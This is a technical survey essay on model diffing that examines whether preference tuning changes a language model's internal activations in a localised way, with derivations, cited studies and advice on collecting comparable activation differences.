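# Activation differences between base and fine-tuned language models, and whether preference tuning changes them in a localised way

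## What an activation difference is and what "localised" can mean

An activation difference is the change that fine-tuning makes to a language model's internal state on a given piece of text. To compute one, a researcher runs the same text through versions of a model from before and after a stage of training, records the vector of numbers at the same point inside each network, and subtracts the earlier vector from the later one. This is part of model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning changed inside a model by comparing it with its earlier version. Model diffing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs. The LessWrong entry on *model diffing* traces the phrase to a post on the views of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, and credits the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic with popularising it. Software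 engineers review new code by reading what changed since the last version, and one might hope to review the safety of a model the same way.

Several researchers have suggested that preference tuning, which trains a model on judgements of which response is better, changes activations in a systematic and localised way. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) concluded from experiments on a one-billion-parameter Llama model that preference alignment is "directional, sparse, and ultimately localized within a mid-layer bottleneck". This conclusion contains several claims that have to be judged separately because they need different evidence.

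### The residual stream and the stages of training

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

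Information that a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream also has no privileged basis, so rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 512th entry of the vector therefore has no meaning of its own, and calling a change "sparse" means little unless we specify the set of directions in which it is sparse.

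Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is the base model, which post-training turns into a chat model. The usual first stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example conversations so that the model answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Preference tuning usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, then train the language model to score well on it, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the probabilities the supervised model gave them.

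Many recent pipelines add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right. Its algorithms resemble those of RLHF, but it uses no preference judgements, so a checkpoint with "RL" in its name has not necessarily been preference-tuned. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes SFT followed by preference tuning and then RL. For the 7-billion-parameter conversational version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million SFT examples and about 260,000 preference pairs, and notes that SFT started from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning version. The developers of Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), used a different order, running RL before DPO and then adding a final alignment stage.

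### The difference itself

For a text x, a layer and a token position, the activation difference is

δ(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x),

where h is the residual stream just after that layer. The two runs must use the same tokens, and the subtraction makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so that both models begin with the same coordinate system.

Researchers compute δ at different layers and token positions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses the middle layer and averages δ over 10,000 pieces of pretraining text, separately for each of the first five token positions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same method, which takes little compute because activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the models need to process only the opening tokens. *Delta Activations*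 (Xu, Sethi and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token at the final layer and averages over five generic prompts, which gives a single vector for each fine-tuned model. An average keeps the part of the change that is common to all the inputs and cancels much of what varies between them. Studies that look only at averages therefore tend to find a constant shift, even if the rest of the change varies from input to input.

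The length of δ also needs a reference scale. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) rescales all activations to a common length, then divides the squared distance between the two models' activations by the typical spread of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. On this scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as the original model's activations typically differ between neutral prompts.

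Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give two reasons to study the difference rather than the chat model directly. First, fine-tuning typically uses far less compute than pretraining, so they expect its effects to be limited in scope and easier to understand than the whole model. Second, it often introduces unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) illustrates the compute gap, putting pretraining at 2,664,000 GPU hours and all of post-training at 5,000, under 0.2% of the total. That figure is dated, however. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift towards training leading models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning. For those models, the compute argument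 is weaker for post-training as a whole, though it may still hold for the preference stage alone.

### Four tools

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned dictionary of directions. It approximates an activation as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_D d_D,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a strength that depends on the token and is zero for nearly all of the D entries. One entry, with its direction and its strengths, is a latent. Researchers hope that a latent corresponds to a concept a person can name, and they check this by reading the texts on which it is strongest. Variants of the method build the dictionary from both models at once (crosscoders) or from δ alone (diff-SAEs).

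Activation patching replaces part of one model's activations with another's and measures how the output changes. Chaudhury, for example, ran both models on the same text, replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with the tuned model's, and measured how far the base model moved towards the response people preferred.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* steered fine-tuned models with scaled-up versions of their own average δ. With this steering, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

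Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(p‖q) is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of p·log(p/q). Suppose the chat model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If an intervention moves the base model to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04, so the intervention has closed 90% of the KL gap at that token. We can use this percentage to compare how much of the behavioural change different pieces of δ account for.

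### Four meanings of "localised"

A claim that preference tuning produces localised shifts can mean any of the following.

- **Few directions.** Collect δ over many tokens, and nearly all the vectors lie close to a subspace of low dimension. Researchers often summarise this with an effective rank, a single number for how many directions carry most of the variance.
- **Few dictionary features.** A small number of latents accounts for δ. This can mean few latents on any one token or few in total, and the two are easy to confuse.
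- **Few layers.** The change arises, or takes effect, in a small part of the network's depth.
- **Few tokens or inputs.** δ is large, or matters for the output, only at certain positions or on certain kinds of text, and elsewhere the two models are nearly the same.

A change can be confined to one direction and still be present in all layers, on all tokens and for all inputs. Suppose that δ = c at every layer and every token, where c is a fixed nonzero vector. Stacking the differences from N tokens as rows gives a matrix whose rows are all c, so it has rank one. Standard tools can miss this change. A principal component analysis that subtracts the mean first will find no variance, and an SAE trained on these differences can store c in its constant term b, so that no latent activates.

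A change can also be sparse on each token, or confined to one position, and still span many dimensions. If tuning taught the model a thousand rare topics, each with its own direction and each present on very few tokens, any single token would involve at most one latent, but the whole collection could span a thousand dimensions. If the model changed only at the token just before its reply begins, and the change depended on the request in a complicated way, it could still fill hundreds of directions across most layers.

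"Few layers" is also ambiguous, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If training changes only layer 5, so that it now adds c, and nothing later removes c, then δ is zero before layer 5 and non-zero at every layer after it. The layers that training changed, the layers where δ is non-zero and the layers where an intervention changes the output can be three different sets.

Something close to the constant-vector case occurs in real models. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on narrow tasks, such as always choosing the risky option. They trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay frozen) on a single layer. The adapter had rank 64, so it could have added vectors in up to 64 independent directions. They compared every pair of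 the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarities, ignoring sign, were almost always close to one, so the change used about one direction and also appeared on unrelated text. Because the experimenters chose to train the adapter on a single layer, the result doesn't show where training would otherwise have put the change.

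In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematical reasoning. The last-layer vector had most of its effect on the first generated token, where it raised the probability of openings such as "To" and "Step". The method restricted this vector's change to one direction, but the concentration of its effect on few tokens was an experimental finding.

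### Systematic changes and causal ones

A change is systematic if the same shift appears across prompts and appears again when someone repeats the training with another random seed or another sample of data. This is separate from whether the change is localised. After the adapter experiment, Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, and five training runs on the same task gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. Each run's solution was localised, since it was a single vector, but its direction did not repeat across runs. A study of one chat model cannot detect this variation because it covers only one training run.

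Xu and colleagues found evidence of recurrence. They fine-tuned 15 variants of each of three base models, three in each of five domains, with no training examples shared between variants. They scored how tightly the variants clustered by domain, on a scale from −1 to +1. The score averaged 0.61 using each variant's average δ and −0.04 using its raw adapter weights. The three variants in a domain were trained on separate slices of one dataset, so the clusters may partly reflect that dataset's format. Because each variant is represented by a single averaged vector, the result does not show how many directions, layers or tokens the change occupies. The fine-tuning was supervised, so the result is not direct evidence about RLHF or DPO.

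A measured activation difference may have no effect on the model's output. Chaudhury's patching experiment provides causal evidence, because it changes an activation and measures the effect on the output. Chaudhury also fitted a LASSO regression (a linear fit that pushes most coefficients to zero) to predict the patching effect from the length of δ at each layer, but this evidence is correlational. A long δ at some layer may be left over from an earlier layer and unused by later ones, while a short δ may be enough to change the output.

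A causal experiment can show that a simple change is enough to produce a behaviour without showing that training made that change. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning on most mathematics tests, so a handful of added vectors can produce most of the gain. Full fine-tuning could alter every weight, however, and may have reached the same scores in a different way. Finding out whether it did requires measuring δ for the fully fine-tuned model.

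### What base-against-chat comparisons mix together

Most published comparisons set a base model against the finished chat model. Minder and colleagues did so with Gemma 2 2B, and Chaudhury with Llama 3.2 1B. For a model that went through SFT and then preference tuning, the difference on any text, layer and token splits exactly in two:

h_chat − h_base = (h_SFT − h_base) + (h_chat − h_SFT).

Only the second bracket is the change due to preference tuning, and a researcher who has just the first and last checkpoints can measure only the sum. The brackets are vectors, so they may reinforce each other or partly cancel. A low rank or a mid-layer peak in the total could come entirely from the supervised stage.

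Chaudhury's study shows how easily supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning can be confused. The text describes the tuned Llama model as the product of SFT, while a figure caption labels the same comparison as DPO against base. The 80 test cases were pairs of preferred and rejected responses from a human-preference dataset, but testing on preference data does not show that preference tuning caused the measured change. Showing that requires a checkpoint saved between SFT and preference tuning. The developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus have released such checkpoints.

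## Why the difference might be simpler than the activations, and why it might not

There are several reasons to expect the activation difference δ to be simpler than the activations it comes from. In any kind of fine-tuning, the two models share most of their content, weight updates often have low rank, and training tends to reuse mechanisms that the base model already has. In preference tuning, the gradient of the loss also has a simple form, and the KL penalty keeps the tuned model near its starting point. None of these reasons proves that δ has few directions or few features.

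### Shared content cancels

The two models read the same text and start from the same weights, so they should represent most of a sentence in the same way, and subtraction removes whatever they share. To see how much it removes, take a single direction in the residual stream, and let b and t be the components of the base and tuned activations along it. Suppose that over many tokens both have variance σ² and that their correlation is ρ. Then

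Var(t − b) = Var(t) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(t, b) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

When ρ = 0.99, δ has only 2% of the activations' variance along that direction. When ρ = 0.5, it has the same variance as the activations, and when ρ is lower, it has more.

This makes δ short but doesn't restrict its direction. Suppose the correlation between the two models' activations is the same, ρ, in every direction. If each model's activations have covariance matrix Σ, and the covariance between the two models is ρΣ, then the covariance matrix of δ is 2(1 − ρ)Σ. This is a multiple of Σ, so each direction has the same share of the total variance in δ as in the activations. Any measure of dimension that ignores overall scale therefore has the same value for both.

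Cancellation lowers the dimension only if the disagreement between the models is concentrated in a few directions. For example, two models might have activations with 1,000 uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1, and correlate at 0.999 in 995 of them and at 0.5 in the other five. Each of the 995 directions then contributes 0.002 to the variance of δ and each of the other five contributes 1, so those five hold about 72% of the total.

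Uneven correlation can also have the opposite effect. Suppose ten directions have variance 100 and a thousand have variance 1, so the ten large directions account for half the variance of the activations. If fine-tuning preserves the large directions well (ρ = 0.99) and the small ones poorly (ρ = 0.5), the large directions each contribute 2 to the variance of δ and the small ones each contribute 1. The ten large directions then account for only about 2% of that variance, and δ has a higher dimension than the activations.

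The difference δ can be more or less sparse than the activations, depending on what fine-tuning changed. If we write both activations in one dictionary, as a constant plus a sum of directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ in the base model and f′ᵢ in the tuned model, the constant cancels and δ is the sum of (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ. If fine-tuning changed only three strengths, δ has three latents. If it slightly changed the strength of every active latent, δ has at least as many latents as the activation, and more if the two models activate different ones. A small rotation of the dictionary's directions makes δ even less sparse, because it adds a separate correction vector for each active latent.

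### Low-rank weight updates

The idea that fine-tuning needs few degrees of freedom is older than chat models. One version uses the intrinsic dimension of a task, roughly the smallest number of trainable parameters, spread at random over the whole network, that comes close to the performance of full training. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) credits Li and colleagues in 2018 and Aghajanyan and colleagues in 2021 with observing that supervised fine-tuning makes low-rank weight updates, and Hu and colleagues in 2022 with using this in LoRA. LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding a trained product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change has rank at most r.

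As with trained steering vectors, unrestricted training may not produce a restricted update even when one is enough for the task. Intrinsic dimension also differs from rank, because moving all the parameters along a single random direction usually makes a full-rank change to every weight matrix.

Direct evidence about the weights suggests that preference tuning does not make low-rank changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after preference or reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version, while SFT left only 6–15% unchanged in the models they examined. Yet the average DPO update matrix in the 8B model had 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. A sparse matrix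 can have full rank, as the identity matrix does with a single non-zero entry in each row. The updates were about equally sparse at every depth, except in the normalisation layers, which barely changed, so they don't support the idea that DPO changes only a few layers.

Rank counts every singular value that is not numerically zero, however small, so a few directions can still dominate an update with a rank of 99.8%. The sparsity figure counts two weights as equal if they differ by less than 0.00001, and the weights are stored in bfloat16, a number format with fewer than three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0001 apart, so a smaller change during training can disappear when the developer saves the checkpoint.

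Research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has examined whether a few directions dominate the weight update. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) splits each update ΔW into rank-one components by singular value decomposition, keeps the largest one, rescales it to the norm of the whole update, and tests how much of the reasoning gain remains. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) cites earlier work in which a rank-one approximation recovered most of the performance, and finds that the rank-one share of the update grows early in training and is larger under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

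The rescaling matters because the remaining pieces hold almost all the energy of the update (the sum of its squared singular values), according to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026). If the largest piece held 1% of the energy, rescaling would multiply it by ten. The test would then show that an amplified version of one direction is enough to improve reasoning, even though training changed the weights mostly in other directions.

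It is unclear how far any of this carries over between stages of training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) looks at "principal" weights, the largest ones in a low-rank approximation of the original matrix, and finds that RLVR updates them less often than chance would predict, whereas SFT targets them. On SFT, *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) cites a finding by Biderman and colleagues that full fine-tuning is not low-rank on more complex tasks such as code generation.

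### From weight changes to activation differences

Even a weight update that does have low rank need not produce a low-dimensional δ. If the weight changes are small, a first-order expansion gives the difference after layer L as

δ_L(x) ≈ Σ J(x) ΔW a(x),

where the sum runs over every changed matrix up to layer L. Here a(x) is the vector that the matrix receives in the base model, ΔW a(x) is the resulting change in the matrix's output, and the Jacobian J(x) describes how a small change in that output moves the residual stream at layer L. Attention also carries changes forward from earlier tokens, so the full sum includes those positions too. The approximation drops terms in which two weight changes multiply each other.

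If ΔW has rank r, then ΔW a(x) stays within r dimensions for every input. In each layer, the output projection of the attention block and the last matrix of the feed-forward block write directly into the residual stream. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. A rank-16 update to both matrices in the first 13 layers can write in up to 16 × 2 × 13 = 416 dimensions, or 18% of the space. At rank 89, updates to the same 26 matrices could cover the whole space, since 89 × 26 exceeds 2,304.

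The count of 416 covers only direct writes. An update to the query or key matrices changes which earlier tokens the attention block reads from, and the altered mixture then passes through the original output projection, which can write in far more than 16 directions. The Jacobian also depends on the text. A single direction written at layer 3 reaches layer 13 partly unchanged, through the residual connection, and partly through the responses of the intervening layers, which differ from one input to the next. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) write in *MetaSteer* that the direct effect of each of their low-rank attention adapters lies in a subspace of at most r dimensions, while attention and composition across layers make the overall effect richer.

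The expansion also shows how δ could be simple when ΔW is not. Suppose each vector a(x) is the sum of a large common mean m and a small part that varies. Then ΔW a(x) is close to the constant vector ΔW m, whatever the rank of ΔW. A full-rank update can therefore give a nearly one-dimensional δ, while a low-rank update can still give a high-dimensional one. Training can also use far fewer dimensions than the bound allows, as in the rank-64 adapter of Wang and colleagues, which added vectors in about one direction.

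### The direction of the preference gradient

A more specific argument concerns the DPO loss. At the last layer, a language model computes the score of each token y as the inner product of the final hidden state h with a vector u_y, the token's unembedding vector. The log-probability of y is this score minus log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all tokens. When two candidate tokens follow the same prompt, Z is the same for both and cancels:

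log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = ⟨h, u₊ − u₋⟩.

The gradient of this gap with respect to h is v = u₊ − u₋. DPO minimises −log σ(βm), where σ here is the logistic function and m is the gap minus the reference model's gap, which stays fixed during training. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is therefore −βσ(−βm)v. The prompt affects the size of this gradient but not its direction, which depends only on the two tokens.

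*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds on this derivation to argue that DPO adds approximately the same vector to the hidden state for every prompt, and that preference tuning therefore amounts to steering. The derivation alone doesn't support this, because v changes with the token pair. If "Sorry" is preferred to "Sure" in one comparison and "Paris" to "Lyon" in another, the two gradients point along u_Sorry − u_Sure and u_Paris − u_Lyon, which need not be parallel. Jafari and colleagues, who reproduce the derivation, concede that it implies no common direction once the token pair varies.

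In principle, the differences between unembedding vectors can fill the whole space. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that a model such as GPT-2 easily meets this condition, since its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is much larger than its hidden dimension. Whether the differences fill the space in practice depends on the preference data. Raina and colleagues make their low-rank conclusion conditional on the preference vectors clustering around a few attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Checking that condition takes little compute and can be done before any training, by computing v at the first point where the two responses in each preference pair diverge and measuring how many dimensions these vectors occupy.

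The derivation is also exact only at that first point of divergence. After it, the two responses have different preceding text, so their hidden states differ and the Z terms no longer cancel. The gradient of a single token's log-probability is then u_y minus the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. That average changes at every position.

δ also need not follow the gradient, because DPO adjusts the weights and changes h only through them. To first order, a gradient step on one preference pair x′ changes the hidden state on another text x by a multiple of K(x, x′)v′, where v′ is the direction for x′ and K is a matrix that measures how far the two hidden states depend on the same weights. The direction of this change can therefore differ for every x. In the middle layers, the gradient itself also varies with the text, even for a fixed token pair, because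 it is the transposed Jacobian times v.

Raina and colleagues found that, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-family model, the final-layer δ of most held-out prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average δ. This is evidence that δ in that model has a large component that is constant across prompts. But the average δ is a different vector from u₊ − u₋, so this similarity does not confirm the mechanism they derived.

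Preference training does not always give one direction per concept either. Jafari and colleagues trained their attention adapters with the DPO loss and compared the average displacement for each of 150 concepts with a standard steering vector for the same concept. They computed the steering vector by contrasting activations on texts with and without the concept. The two agreed better for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for context-dependent ones, such as argument framing. They note that low agreement with this vector doesn't rule out some other fixed direction.

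### What the KL penalty constrains

RLHF usually penalises drift by β times KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the tuned model and π_ref the supervised checkpoint, and the DPO loss comes from the same objective. The penalty is an average over the tuned model's responses to the training prompts, and it depends only on token probabilities. It doesn't directly limit changes in activations, and it doesn't limit changes of any kind on prompts unlike those in training, so training under it doesn't imply that the model changed only a little inside.

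For a small change δ in the final hidden state, the KL divergence at one token is approximately ½δᵀCδ, where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the model's next-token distribution. If only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, this becomes ½p(1 − p)⟨δ, v⟩², where v is the difference between their unembedding vectors. To this order, only movement along v adds to the KL divergence, and it adds about 250 times less when p = 0.999 than when p = 0.5. The hidden state can therefore change a lot under a small penalty wherever the next token is nearly certain. In earlier layers, δ can also include components that later layers remove or do not use.

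Nielsen and colleagues prove a stronger result for models whose output is a softmax over inner products, a class that includes autoregressive language models. For any ε > 0, they construct two models whose average KL divergence is at most ε but whose hidden representations are far from linear transformations of each other. The construction permutes the unembedding vectors among the tokens and moves the hidden states to match. As the vectors grow longer, both models put nearly all their probability on the same token and the divergence tends to zero, but the hidden states stay just as different. This existence proof shows that a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small δ, but it does not estimate how large δ usually is. The two models also do not come from a shared starting point, as a base model and its descendant do.

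The penalty also doesn't favour a concentrated change. It grows with the square of δ, so ten small movements in different directions can be penalised less than one movement of their combined length. Unlike the LASSO penalty, a squared penalty doesn't set small coefficients exactly to zero. Mukherjee and colleagues found that KL regularisation had little effect on how sparse the weight updates were. SimPO, a preference method without a KL term, left 86.5% of a Llama 3 8B model's weights unchanged, in the same range as methods with one. They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to produce.

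*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* mentions a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs is biased towards solutions with the smallest KL divergence. This bias might explain why RLVR updates stay low-rank. DPO normally trains on a fixed set of responses, often from other models, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it, even if it holds for RLVR.

### Reuse of existing mechanisms

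Fine-tuning may also change little because the base model can already do most of what the tuned model does. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies entity tracking, which means keeping track of which properties belong to which object in a text. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at this than their base model. The researchers located the circuit (the set of components that performs the task) in the base model and found that the fine-tuned models use largely the same one, which still tracks the position of the correct entity. This circuit performed better inside the fine-tuned models than the complete base model did. The researchers traced most of the improvement to better handling of the positional information.

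Reuse of this kind makes a prediction about which directions δ contains. If the tuned model runs the same mechanisms with different strengths, δ should lie mostly along directions that the base model already uses, and a dictionary trained on the base model should be able to rebuild it. The number of directions is another matter. Suppose fine-tuning strengthened every mechanism by 10%, so that the tuned activation is 1.1 times the base activation. Then δ is 0.1 times the base activation. All of it is reuse, and it has exactly the dimension and sparsity of the activations themselves. (The correlation between the models is 1 in this case, and δ survives only because the variances differ.)

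The study also covers only one ability, in models fine-tuned on mathematics, so it does not show what preference tuning does to the rest of a network. Iofinova and Alistarh summarise earlier studies, mostly in synthetic settings, as showing that alignment training adds a fairly narrow wrapper over existing functions, which further training can easily undo. Such a wrapper could be active on only a few kinds of request and still involve many activation directions when it is active.

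*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model that reuse and sparsity do not always occur together. The model is a diagonal linear network, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs but builds each coefficient from products of two trainable weights. Many settings of the coefficients fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, and training selects the one that minimises a penalty. Depending on the scale of the initial weights, this penalty behaves like a sum of absolute values, which favours changing few coefficients, or like a sum of squares, which spreads the change over many.

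Fine-tuning can also favour features the network learned in pretraining. In one regime the network reuses those features but makes a dense change, while in another it makes a sparse change but ignores them. An intermediate regime combines reuse with sparsity, and the network can reach it if its earlier layer starts with smaller weights than its later one. Experiments with image classifiers and with small transformers trained on modular arithmetic showed that these initial weight scales also affect how well fine-tuning generalises. The theory does not establish which regime a pretrained language model is in.

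## Collecting differences that can be compared

To collect activation differences, a researcher chooses two checkpoints, runs the same tokens through both, and saves the residual stream at chosen layers and positions. A mistake at any of these steps can create differences that training did not cause or hide differences that it did cause.

### The model pair and its tokens

The later checkpoint has to descend from the earlier one, and model names can be misleading. Blasi Núñez and colleagues worked with both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The developers made the Coder model by training the Qwen2.5 base model on over 5.5 trillion more tokens of code-heavy data and then instruction-tuning the result, so it does not descend from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the names suggest it does. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's would mix the effects of the extra pretraining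 with those of two separate rounds of instruction tuning. To study preference tuning, the right pair is the checkpoints immediately before and after that stage.

The two models also need the same architecture, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* assumes for every method it compares. Equal width is not enough, because two unrelated networks can both have 4,096-dimensional residual streams, and subtracting their activations will run without an error but produce a meaningless result.

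The next check is the tokeniser. Post-training sometimes adds control tokens to the vocabulary, and the base model has no embeddings for them. The safest approach is to tokenise each text once and give both models the same list of token IDs. If each model's default settings are used instead, one may add a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) and the other may not. Every later position is then off by one, and δ compares the activations of different tokens.

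### Plain text or chat template

A chat template marks the start and end of each speaker's turn with control tokens. These tokens are rare in the base model's pretraining data, so on templated text part of δ reflects only that the chat model has learned their function. Plain text avoids this problem, but the chat model may not behave as an assistant without its template, and δ may then leave out changes that appear only in conversation. Using the template for the chat model alone is worse than either option, because the two models then process different tokens.

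One solution is to collect δ in both formats and on plain text with labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:", which both models can process, and to report the three sets of results separately. The problem mostly disappears when the earlier checkpoint has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same template, which is another reason to use that pair to study preference tuning.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It measured how much more each feed-forward block (MLP) raises the scores of refusal words, relative to compliance words, for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The main comparison used the tuned models' chat templates and measured those models just before the answer, but measured the base models at the last input token. The paper then repeated the comparison on six pairs, using the same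 input and position for both models. Post-training still strengthened the effect in all six pairs, but the layers where it was strongest varied between models, whereas the main comparison had found it concentrated in late layers. A claim about which layers changed may therefore depend more on the choice of template and position than a claim that something changed.

Templates also differ between model families. Blasi Núñez and colleagues note that Gemma has no separate system role and that Llama's template inserts a date before the system prompt. They left out the date tokens so that positions would match across models. If a template fills in the current date, the tokens will also differ between runs on different days.

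### Which texts

Web text resembles the data both models were pretrained on, and it shows general changes, including on topics unrelated to the fine-tuning. It may miss changes that appear only when the prompt contains a request. User prompts show how the models process a request before answering it.

The chat model's own answers cover the tokens where its new behaviour occurs, but the chat model assigns these answers high probability and the base model often does not. Part of δ may come from the base model processing unfamiliar text. A researcher can test for this by collecting δ on both models' answers to the same prompts. If a result holds on both sets of answers, it does not depend on which model generated the text.

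Minder and colleagues used a mixture of web and chat data for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), from the research training programme MATS, describes a similar mixture for the same two models. That mixture combines part of the web corpus FineWeb with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The conversations predate Gemma 2, so the answers in them come from other models.

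Changing the proportions of a mixture would also change any summary of the pooled data, such as an effective rank, even if the models stayed the same. Suppose the average squared length of δ is 1 on web tokens and 9 on chat tokens. Chat tokens then account for 90% of the total squared length in an equal mixture, but only 50% if they make up a tenth of the tokens.

### Layers, positions and scale

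Minder and colleagues and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* both use the middle layer, on the expectation that its representations are the richest. This is reasonable for interpreting δ, but data from one layer can't show that a change is confined to the middle of the network. Saving data from every layer for fewer tokens is better for testing that.

Activations usually get longer with depth, since each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose training adds a vector of length 5 at an early layer and no later layer alters it. If a typical activation has length 50 at layer 6 and 200 at layer 20, δ still has length 5 at layer 20 but has fallen from 10% of the activation's length to 2.5%. A paper should therefore report both the absolute and relative length of δ.

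Most transformers also normalise the residual stream after the last layer, before computing token scores. Some software returns the last layer's vector with this normalisation applied but the other layers' vectors without it. This mismatch alone may cause a sudden jump or drop in δ at the last layer.

Fine-tuning can change the length of activations too. Minder and colleagues observed larger norms in the Gemma 2 2B chat model than in the base model. If both activations at a token point in roughly the same direction but one is longer, much of δ points along the base activation. The rescaling that Blasi Núñez and colleagues use removes this part of the change. To keep the two parts separate, we can write

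δ = (α − 1)h_base + r, with α = ⟨h_tuned, h_base⟩ / ‖h_base‖²,

where α measures the stretch along the base activation and r is the part of δ at right angles to it.

The first few tokens need special care because their activations can be many times longer than those of other tokens. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks because attention heads often put much of their attention on them regardless of content. In Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, fewer than 0.2% of activations exceed a high threshold for length, and all of these occur on BOS tokens or within the first ten positions. In Mistral 7B, newline tokens have outliers as well. A small number of outliers can dominate an average. If δ is 100 times as long on one token in 500 as on the others, that token contributes 10,000 of every 10,499 units of squared length, or about 95%. The collected differences would then look nearly one-dimensional because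 of a single kind of token.

Researchers differ in how they treat these positions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* skips the first 16 positions when it estimates how directions in the middle of the network affect the output, but it measures δ on the first five because earlier work had found clear traces of fine-tuning there. Reporting results with and without the early positions shows whether a finding depends on them.

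A related mistake is to count the same vector many times. At template positions before the user's prompt, each model's activation is the same for every prompt, because later tokens cannot affect it. A dataset of 10,000 prompts therefore yields only one distinct δ at each of those positions. Including all 10,000 copies makes δ look lower-dimensional than it is.

The final step is to store δ with both raw activations, the token IDs, the positions and the type of text. The raw activations are needed to compute the relative lengths and α, and they let other people apply a different normalisation later. At 32-bit precision, a million tokens at one layer of Gemma 2 2B take about 9 GB per model. Using bfloat16 would halve this, but its rounding can erase small activation differences, as it can with small weight changes.

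### Whether subtraction makes sense

Subtracting activations assumes that a direction means the same thing in both models. In principle it need not, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. If fine-tuning rotated every activation by 10 degrees and adjusted the weights to match, the model would behave the same, but δ would be 17% as long as the activations. With a 60-degree rotation, δ would be as long as the activations. The training loss doesn't favour the old coordinates, so they should persist only because the two models share a starting point and fine-tuning usually doesn't move the weights far from it.

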